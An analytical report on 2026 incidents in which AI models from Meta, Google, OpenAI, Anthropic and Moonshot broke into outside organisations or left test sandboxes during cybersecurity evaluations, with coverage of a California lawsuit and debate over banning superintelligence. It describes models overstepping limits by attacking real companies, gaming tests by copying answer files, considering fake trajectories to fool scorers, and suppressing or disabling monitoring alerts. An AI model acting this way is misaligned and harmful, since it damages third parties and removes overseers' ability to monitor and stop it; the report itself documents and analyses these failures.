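On 5 August 2026, the day after AISI published its incident report, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company during a cybersecurity test. A report about the Chinese AI developer Moonshot followed on 6 August, and Google confirmed three break-ins on 18 September. Outsiders know much less about these cases than about those at OpenAI and Anthropic, because none of the three developers appears to have published a study of what its model did. The evidence comes mostly from spokespeople and anonymous sources who spoke to journalists and, in Moonshot's case, from the firm that ran the test.

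### Meta's Muse Spark 1.1

The Information first reported the Meta incident in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. According to Reuters' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports* (2026), the report cited people familiar with the matter, who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had breached an unidentified company and changed the company's internal systems.

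Meta's own account is a short statement to reporters, most of which CNN quotes in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had also built Anthropic's tests, "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation". It said the model had then "exploited a security vulnerability", and compared this to the cases other developers had already reported.

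Meta did not name the model, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) points out, so the version number depends on The Information's sources. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, but its statement gives no date for the break-in, so it is unclear whether the model was already on sale at the time.

News reports differ slightly on when the case became public. Osmonbekov's Fortune article, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), dates The Information's story to Thursday 6 August. An Associated Press story in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), dates Meta's statement to Thursday too. But Reuters was already relaying The Information's story at 23:31 UTC on Wednesday, and a later Reuters report on CTV News, *Meta AI model hacks another company during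 testing*, dates Meta's confirmation to Wednesday. Meta probably repeated its statement to more newsrooms the next day. On either date, the case was public a month before the CNews article.

What the model did is harder to establish. Meta told the Associated Press that the vulnerability was in "a third-party service", which could be a website, an application or something else that a company runs online. Some later reports call it a website. The Information's sources went further and described changes to the victim's internal systems, which a model would not need to reach to exploit a public website. Meta has not said what the model changed, whether it copied any data, or whether it stopped by itself. Huo (2026) fairly called the statement "very brief and vague" on NPR, in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

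The Associated Press story opens by saying that the model "accessed the internet on its own". Nobody told the model to go online, but a reader could take the phrase to mean that it had defeated a barrier. Meta and Irregular both say the setup left the connection open. Irregular told Reuters this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Both companies had some interest in calling the case a setup error, Meta because the error was Irregular's and Irregular because an open connection sounds less alarming than an escape. Still, their explanation fits what Anthropic had found in its own records.

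It is not entirely clear how isolated the test was meant to be. A person familiar with the situation told Gold that some test environments give models limited internet access to imitate real threats, and that this test had a rare "issue in the setup". Meta's use of "inadvertently" suggests that it expected no access at all. Both accounts could be true if Irregular ran some tests with a connection and some without, and mixed up the settings.

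Meta learned of the break-in from Irregular. In Fortune, Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, which helps organisations manage software flaws, criticised Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic for not monitoring their models in real time and was surprised at how long they had taken to notice. The criticism seems justified in Meta's case, though Irregular was running the test and was better placed to see what the model was doing.

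Osmonbekov reported that Meta also promised a "full retrospective once we have all the facts", but Meta does not appear to have published one. Until it does, nobody outside the companies can check whether the model recognised that its target was real. Anthropic devoted most of its September study to that question.

Meta's admission is enough to support the CNews sentence, because a very large technology company's model broke into another company's system without permission during a test, and the public knew about it by 5 August. Gold counted Meta as the third major developer to disclose such a case within a few weeks.

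### OpenAI's case at Irregular

OpenAI had also been a customer of Irregular, and by the end of 5 August it had disclosed that one of its models broke into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*, a running collection of such incidents. The test was another capture-the-flag exercise that Irregular had meant to keep off the internet. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and the model exploited the website there, "mistaking it to be part of the simulated environment".

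This incident is separate from the attack on Hugging Face and much more like the one in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional one. It adds another outside victim of OpenAI's models, though OpenAI describes the victim only as a website, which may not have belonged to a company. OpenAI itself offered the explanation that the model made a mistake, and Anthropic later withdrew part of a similar explanation.

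### Moonshot's Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to make its weights available for download by 27 July. The British and American governments' testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined the model and found that its hacking ability was significantly below that of the most recent leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

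The sandbox story comes from a different test. Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity research startup, ran it and described the results in a blog post on Thursday 6 August, according to ChinaTechNews' *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China's Kimi Broke Out* (2026), which reproduces a Gizmodo article. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) gives the date as 7 August, but a Reuters report in The Standard, *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*, also gives the day as Thursday, so 6 August is very probably right.

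Frontier Security ran this test using Inspect, a free toolkit that AISI wrote for testing AI models, and a set of AISI's hacking tasks. Many headlines mentioned the UK institute, which could suggest that it ran this test as well as the one in which Mythos 5 attacked a software project. AISI ran only the Mythos 5 test.

The fullest description of what the model did is in 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3"越狱"，跑到GitHub"抄答案"！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) ["Kimi K3 'jailbreaks' and goes to GitHub to 'copy the answers'! Is it out of control, or is there a hole in the test?"]. The sandbox blocked most of the internet but allowed some sites, including GitHub, so that software packages could be maintained. Kimi K3 probed the network and found that it could reach GitHub. It then used "git clone", the ordinary command for copying a project from GitHub, to download the test's official code, which included the answers.

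Frontier Security called this *specification gaming*, which means achieving the stated goal (here, the right answer) without doing the work the goal was supposed to require. Specification gaming is close to the reward hacking that OpenAI found in its training runs, but the term does not imply that anyone had rewarded the model for it.

Kimi K3 did not enter any outside company's systems. The Chinese technology writer 衡宇 reported in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026) that it attacked nothing once it was online. A Bloomberg story published by The Star, *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026), likewise says that it did not try to breach other companies' websites. GitHub is an outside company, but it lets anybody copy a public project, so Kimi K3 needed no stolen password, and it exploited no flaw in GitHub's systems.

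"Escape" is too strong a word for what Kimi K3 did. It used a connection that the sandbox allowed, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find an unknown flaw in Artifactory before they could reach the internet in July. Frontier Security had not meant Kimi K3 to see the answers, so the model cheated on the test. But the download was hardly an unauthorised action of the kind that the other developers reported, because the system's owner had permitted it.

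The case does not show that Kimi K3 would have behaved better than the American models in their position. As 衡宇 observed, the answers were freely available, so the model had no reason to attack anything. OpenAI's agents also looked for information about their test, but some of what they wanted was private.

Frontier Security was more critical of the model. Its chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged that the sandbox had a hole but argued that Kimi K3's use of it showed that the model lacked safeguards that other advanced models usually have. Paul Kassianik, a researcher at the company, said that the model was very good at finding a way to its goal and had nothing to stop it from cheating.

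The comparison with other models is hard to accept, because by 6 August models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all gone further than copying public files. According to The Standard, the company's researchers also warned that other models with strong reasoning and similar access could probably find the same shortcut, which makes the behaviour look less specific to Kimi K3.

According to 衡宇's Chinese account, an AISI spokesperson told the magazine WIRED that Frontier Security's claims about AISI's Inspect software were inaccurate and irresponsible. AISI said that users have to configure Inspect for their own purposes, that it had published detailed guidance on how to do so, and that the testers' setup had caused the problem. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings.

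These statements are consistent. If the default settings allow a connection to GitHub and the test answers are there, a tester who keeps those settings leaves the answers accessible. The dispute is about who should have blocked that access. Either way, the fault lay with the people who designed or ran the test, as it did at Irregular, although the consequences here were trivial.

Moonshot declined to comment when 每日经济新闻 asked, so the developer has offered no explanation of its own.

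The story quickly reached Russian technology readers. The security news site SecurityLab published Antipov's (2026) *Kimi K3 против песочницы* ("Kimi K3 versus the sandbox") on 8 August, with a headline that gave the score as 1:0 to the AI. CNews could easily have known about the case, but the case can't explain the words "broke into the IT systems of other companies".

### Four developers by 8 August

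At 14:11 on the same day, the Russian political news site АПН published *За короткое время четыре крупнейших ИИ-разработчика сообщили о потере контроля над ИИ-моделями* ("In a short time, four of the largest AI developers have reported losing control of AI models"). The four developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot.

The article resembles the CNews sentence in several ways. АПН wrote that OpenAI's models had "вышли из-под контроля" (gone out of control), the expression CNews used a month later. It quoted Anthropic's admission of "несанкционированный доступ" (unauthorised access) to the real systems of three organisations. It also reported that Meta's model had broken into "сайт другой компании" (another company's website) during a cybersecurity test. It linked to a Guardian article of 5 August for the Meta case and to the Russian technology site 3DNews for the other three.

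The article shows that the idea of several large developers losing control of their models in tests was in the Russian press by early August. CNews did not necessarily use the article, despite the resemblance, since any Russian journalist summarising these events would need much the same words.

The count needs two corrections. Moonshot had not reported losing control of anything; that claim came from Frontier Security. The total also combines three developers whose models had broken into other organisations with one whose model had copied public files. АПН got the details right, writing only that Kimi K3 had got out of its sandbox, but a reader who saw just the headline would think the four cases were equivalent.

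АПН also attached a notice to Meta's name, stating that Russia has declared the company extremist and banned it. Russian media routinely add this notice. CNews might have written "several technology giants" instead of naming the companies partly to avoid having to include it, though there is no evidence of this.

Other writers made similar lists that week. 衡宇, also writing on 8 August, listed Kimi K3 after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Willison had listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta two days earlier, before the news about Moonshot, and joked that Google's Gemini needed to catch up on accidentally attacking other companies.

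Hinton had also commented on the incidents by then, on 5 August at Ai4, an AI conference in Las Vegas. According to Egan's CNN article *Godfather of AI*, he found them "somewhat scary" and expected "lots of nasty cyberattacks". He argued that as AI systems become more intelligent they will have "more and more ability to escape control". Egan lists the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases as background, along with AISI's test. The Russian agency ПРАЙМ was probably referring to these comments when it mentioned Hinton's remarks of a month earlier.

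Hinton connected the break-ins with his worries about control in August, not in the statement of 7 September. If the CNews writer remembered the Las Vegas remarks, putting the two subjects side by side would have been natural.

### Google's Gemini

None of these August lists includes Google, although its model broke into three companies in May, before the attack on Hugging Face. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal found out about them.

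Sabin (2026), in the Axios report *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes the test as another of Irregular's capture-the-flag exercises. Gemini had to retrieve information from software belonging to a fictional company, which had the same name as a real one. Irregular told The Wall Street Journal that the model had internet access by mistake.

In one case, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In the other two, it got into protected systems with login details it had found in a public repository. Both are basic techniques, similar to how Anthropic's models had exploited weak passwords. Sabin gives no version number for Gemini, and the companies remain unnamed.

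Google has not publicly explained how one shared name led Gemini to three companies. Several firms may have had the same or a similar name, or the model may have followed links from one to the next.

Google said that the model ended each intrusion after determining that it was in a real company's systems. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, it reportedly retrieved no information from them. If so, Gemini behaved considerably better than Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company that it had recognised as real. But the claim is Google's, and outsiders have no transcripts to check it against. Anthropic's research model also stopped in its original run, but rarely did so in replays. Gemini would need to go through the same experiment before one could conclude that it is more careful.

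Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. She did not apologise for the delay in the remarks Sabin quotes. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July and fixed the known problems on its side weeks before the news came out.

Google therefore knew for about seven weeks before it told the public. During that time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed cases involving the same contractor. According to a Wall Street Journal passage that Willison quotes, Google's reason for the delay was that the model had not harmed the companies and had stopped as soon as it identified them as real. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also reports that Google did not think the incidents required public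 disclosure.

This is a weak reason. Telling the victims was more urgent than telling the public, and Google did tell them. But other AI developers and their testers could have learned from the case, and the public was then trying to work out how common such break-ins were. If companies had to disclose only harmful intrusions, each developer would also be left to judge the harm its own model had done.

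The Wall Street Journal called this the "first known breakout by Google's AI" in a headline that Willison reproduces and The Indian Express also used. "First known" helps date the case, but "breakout" is misleading in the same way as the reports that Meta's model had gone online by itself. Kerns attributed the incident to human error, which fits the evidence better, at least for the internet connection.

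CNews almost certainly did not mean Google's case, because it published its article on the morning of 8 September, ten days before that case was first reported. Sabin's article went online at almost exactly midnight UTC at the end of 18 September, which was Friday evening in the United States. Willison had linked to The Wall Street Journal's report a few minutes earlier. Somebody at Irregular or Google could in theory have told a Russian journalist sooner, but nothing suggests that anybody did, and a newsroom with such a scoop would hardly have given it only one unattributed sentence.

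People who read the CNews article today are likely to think, mistakenly, of Google, because the phrase "technology giants" fits it well and its model broke into several companies. Later summaries that list Google with the other developers make this mistake easier to make.

With Google's admission, four developers had reported break-ins during Irregular's tests.

| Developer | Victims in Irregular's tests, as the developer first described them | When the case became public | How it became public |
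|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | 30 July | Anthropic searched its records and announced the result |
| OpenAI | One website | By 5 August | OpenAI announced it |
| Meta | One company | 5 August | The Information reported it and Meta confirmed it |
| Google | Three companies | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal reported it and Google confirmed it |

The second column adds up to eight victims, but that total may count the same company more than once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described a fictional target whose name matched a real one, so models from several developers may have attacked the same company one after another. That would fit Anthropic's suspicion that other AI agents had broken into the website before Opus 4.7 did. Because the developers have not named the victims, outsiders cannot tell how many different companies there were.

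## Whether the models were out of control

CNews claimed that AI models had broken into other companies and had gone out of control. The first claim can be checked against documents. The second is harder to assess because "out of control" has several meanings, in Russian as in English. For a model in a test, it can mean that the model left the environment it was allowed to use, that it acted against its instructions, that its developer did not notice what it was doing, or that its developer could not stop it.

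| Incident | Left its permitted environment | Acted against instructions | Developer did not notice | Developer could not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | For nine days | No |
| Anthropic's models in Irregular's tests | Yes | No explicit limit on where to look | For up to seven months | Nobody tried |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | No, it had internet access | No explicit ban | AISI ran the test and took three days | No |
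| Meta's model | Yes | Not disclosed | Until Irregular told Meta | Not disclosed |
| Google's Gemini | Yes | Not disclosed | Until Irregular told Google | Not disclosed |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | No, the sandbox allowed GitHub | No known ban | Moonshot did not run the test | No sign of it |

The first column hides a large difference, because only OpenAI's agents needed an unknown software flaw to get out.

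KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, pointed out that OpenAI had told its models to hack but had not told them to break into another company's servers. That shows only that the models lacked permission. Better evidence that they were out of control comes from an agent that wrote during the attack that its user had authorised only the target server. Mythos 5 is harder to judge, because its treatment of the GitHub maintainer was some of the worst conduct in any of these incidents, but AISI had not explicitly prohibited it. When researchers added a prohibition in later replays, the model usually obeyed it, but not always.

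In most of the cases, including the Hugging Face attack, "out of control" fits in the sense that people failed to notice what the models were doing. In August, state attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests of OpenAI's models.

None of the incidents shows a model that kept running after its developer tried to switch it off. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert, and OpenAI shut down the ExploitGym runs once it understood what was happening. Keeping agents contained while they run has been harder. OpenAI closed the escape routes it knew about in early July, but the agents got back online within about a day of the restart. On 20 September, an agent escaped a sandbox through a DNS resolver, which looks up internet addresses. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents'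 go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays Fortune's report that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but that training stopped only two and a half hours later, when someone halted it manually.

More worryingly, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A developer that receives no alert has no reason to press the switch, so this ability could keep it from stopping an agent it would otherwise have shut down.

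"Out of control" is therefore a fair description of the Hugging Face attack in every sense except the last. For the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents, it is fair mainly in the sense that nobody was watching closely enough. None of the incidents involved a machine refusing to be turned off.

### Smarter machines, amoral machines or careless people

In August, Hinton told CNN at the Ai4 conference that AI systems would develop more complex intentions as they got smarter, and that people would not keep control of them "in the simple way of just outthinking them", as Egan reported. He also said that a defender has to stop every attack because an attacker has to succeed only once.

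The Hugging Face attack supports Hinton's claim, since a weaker model might well have failed to find the flaw in OpenAI's package store. The break-ins during Irregular's tests are much weaker evidence, because guessing a password over an open connection doesn't take much intelligence. Newer models have not always behaved worse. In AISI's later experiments, recent Claude models attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 did. This doesn't contradict Hinton's claim, which was about ability, because a model that seldom tries to escape may still be able to. He acknowledged the uncertainty, saying that "nobody really has a clue" about AI in ten years' time.

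Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", also told CNN at the conference, "These models are not evil. They're amoral." He said the models that broke out "didn't know they're cheating" and were only trying to complete their goals.

The first part of Goertzel's account has held up well. Investigators found no grudge against Hugging Face, and the agents were mainly interested in how their test was scored. The second part has not held up, at least for OpenAI's agents, which knew they were cheating. METR, which published its findings three weeks after Goertzel spoke, concluded that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical and joined it anyway. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part, though some perhaps only briefly. At least a fifth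 of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and one considered writing a "sanitized fake trajectory" for the scorer to find. Goertzel's account is closer to what happened with Opus 4.7, which almost never considered whether it had permission.

Goertzel and Hinton disagree less than they appear to in the two quotations. Both want developers to build systems that care about people. A capable machine that is indifferent to everything except its task is also what worries Hinton.

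Others blamed the people who ran the tests. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool got into other secure networks and eventually attacked another company's. The warning signs that OpenAI's staff set aside in June and Irregular's mix-up over a company name give this view plenty of support.

A mistake in the setup explains how a model could reach a stranger's server, but not why Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic first blamed operational mistakes and later judged its models reckless as well. Both explanations can be true, and the practical question is which fault is easier to fix. A sandbox with no route to the internet would have prevented most of these break-ins, whatever the models were inclined to do, but it would not have helped in AISI's test, where the model was supposed to have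 internet access.

### The suspicion of a publicity stunt

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, the Russian business radio station BFM published *ИИ OpenAI вышел из-под контроля и взломал серверы другой компании* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI went out of control and broke into another company's servers"). According to its summary, experts do not rule out a staged publicity campaign.

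The suspicion had some basis at the time. A company that sells AI models can gain from a story about how powerful they are, even an alarming one. OpenAI's first statement also made the company look better than the later record did. KQED reported a comment on X by Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, that could be read as advertising: it was "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously".

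However, the order of events is hard to reconcile with a stunt. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before anybody linked it to OpenAI. If the attack was staged, either Hugging Face made a false report or OpenAI broke into its servers for publicity, which would be a crime and a worse scandal than an accident. Hugging Face also had its own logs, and Modal confirmed the part of the story that involved Modal. The transcripts that METR read would have taken a huge amount of work to fake, but they came from OpenAI, so the victims' records are stronger evidence.

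The incidents also brought bad publicity. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July, and by November it was facing a lawsuit from its home state over the attack. Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after journalists had found out, whereas companies staging a stunt would want people to hear about it.

Outsiders cannot check the other break-ins in the same way, because Anthropic, Meta and Google have not named the victims. A sceptic can reasonably doubt details of those accounts, such as Google's assurance that Gemini stopped by itself. It is harder to doubt that the break-ins happened, because that would mean three competitors and their contractor all invented embarrassing security failures.

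### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. In the complaint, he rejects the idea that the Hugging Face attack was a case of machines going rogue, and says OpenAI's statements had evoked "science fiction fantasies" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

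California bases its case on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants court orders to end the practices, any profits derived from them, and civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. According to the complaint, the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. That is shorter than the four and a half days in other accounts, but it matches the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's own systems.

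The complaint also alleges, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, describes the same allegation as agents escaping containment more than 80 times. But "lost control" covers more cases than "escaped", because an agent that is allowed to use the web can misuse somebody's password without escaping from anything, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

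OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office. But Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

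Pusateri is right that other developers have had break-ins. This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI is uniquely careless, but it doesn't show that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen this attack. OpenAI had already taken Artifactory offline once because agents had seized control of it, so it could have predicted another escape by the same route, even if it couldn't have predicted the details.

The court has not ruled on the allegations. Even California partly blames the models' behavior. The Associated Press quotes its complaint as describing models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive monitors. Bonta argues that a company that knows this about its models is responsible for what they do. If a judge accepts that argument, a developer could not escape liability by saying its model had gone out of control.

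### "Tens of thousands" of incidents

On 26 September, Axios published a much larger number in *Scoop: Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic".

That category is very broad, with examples ranging from hijacking websites and escaping sandboxes to creating message boards and self-prompting, in which a model gives itself new instructions. The total includes failed attempts. Some incidents happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including exercises akin to *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. The sources expected the count to grow.

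Companies run so many tests that a large total is unsurprising. Mills cites Anthropic's published results for Opus 5.5, which tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Anthropic had earlier searched 481 million transcripts and found four serious cases involving outsiders. That is consistent with the much larger Axios total, because Anthropic was looking for severe actions, while the Axios total apparently includes almost anything an evaluator might object to.

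On 28 September, the Russian business site rb.ru published Монахова's *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют десятки тысяч опасных действий ИИ* ("OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of dangerous actions by AI"). The article attributes the information to Axios, but it replaces "problematic" with "dangerous" in the headline and "unauthorised behaviour" in the text. Nobody has shown that all of the steps were dangerous or that all were unauthorised. For example, a model that testers provoke into attacking a practice system has harmed nobody and may have stayed within its permitted environment.

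The number is still worth taking seriously as a sign of how often models test their limits, but not as a count of break-ins. According to Mills, some people inside OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off caused by unusual testing of an unreleased model, and expect later incidents to be milder. Some executives and researchers outside the company doubt that companies can anticipate every way round a safeguard. The escape of 20 September casts some doubt on the more optimistic view, because it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. It also led the company to pause training of its most capable models for a second time.

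### From the incidents to a ban

Andrea Miotti is the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, which wrote the British bill. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in TIME on 23 September, he urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", implying that the world has already had one. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), which TIME published the day Sobel presented the bill, had already linked the British and American proposals to growing fears that powerful systems could escape human control.

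Miotti was already arguing for a worldwide ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), published on 24 June, more than two weeks before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. The incidents gave campaigners an example that was easy to explain, but the underlying argument is about systems far more capable than the ones involved.

In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, conceded that the attack had not caused "any enormous harm" and called it a "canary in the coal mine". He saw the danger in what the companies say they want to build next, and compared it to a zoo, where the more intelligent species is outside the cages.

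Hinton used the incidents in a similar way in September. After briefing US senators on 16 September, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. In an interview with The Atlantic eight days later, he imagined an AI that is told to reduce carbon dioxide and decides to get rid of people. He said a really smart system would see that nobody had meant that, but today's systems care mainly about achieving "whatever goal you give them". *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he gave the Hugging Face attack as an example and said the agents had worked together and conspired to deceive human researchers.

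The last detail overstates the evidence. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering their transcripts aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people. The rest of the example is sound, because the agents did knowingly harm a stranger in pursuit of a narrow goal.

Hinton's September remarks are also a better argument for regulation than for a ban. He asked for independent evaluators to test models and said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, with the purpose "not to stop people developing things". That is hard to reconcile with a bill that would send people to prison for developing one kind of system. The two positions are consistent only if the ban applies to superintelligence alone and the regulation applies to everything short of it.

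Few critics have directly addressed the argument that these incidents justify a ban. Egan reported that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who shared a panel with Hinton in August, objected to "doomerism" and "fear-mongering" in general, but also criticized utopian talk. The news site Zeteo commissioned two essays in September. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) called for immediate action on the warning signs, while the technology critic Paris Marx took the sceptical side.

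The inference also assumes that much more capable systems will still put their task ahead of the limits people set, and that containment and monitoring will not improve fast enough to hold them. The incidents offer some support for both assumptions, but they happened in tests where developers had switched off safeguards, and security researchers told Mills that simple fixes would have avoided parts of what made the Hugging Face attack look so dangerous. The incidents make a strong case for stricter rules on testing, but they support a ban mainly for people who already accept Hinton's point of 7 September that a mistake with superintelligence might be impossible to undo.

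Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation had raised a different difficulty before these incidents, in response to an earlier proposal to halt work on superintelligence until it is safe. According to the Marketing AI Institute's summary, Ball asked how anybody could prove that superintelligence was safe without first building it. Governments would have to set up an approved institution to build it, which would give sole control of the technology to the bodies that already control armies and police. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". A permanent ban would avoid the problem, but its supporters would have to give up the medical and scientific benefits that Hinton expects from AI, or show that less powerful systems can deliver them.
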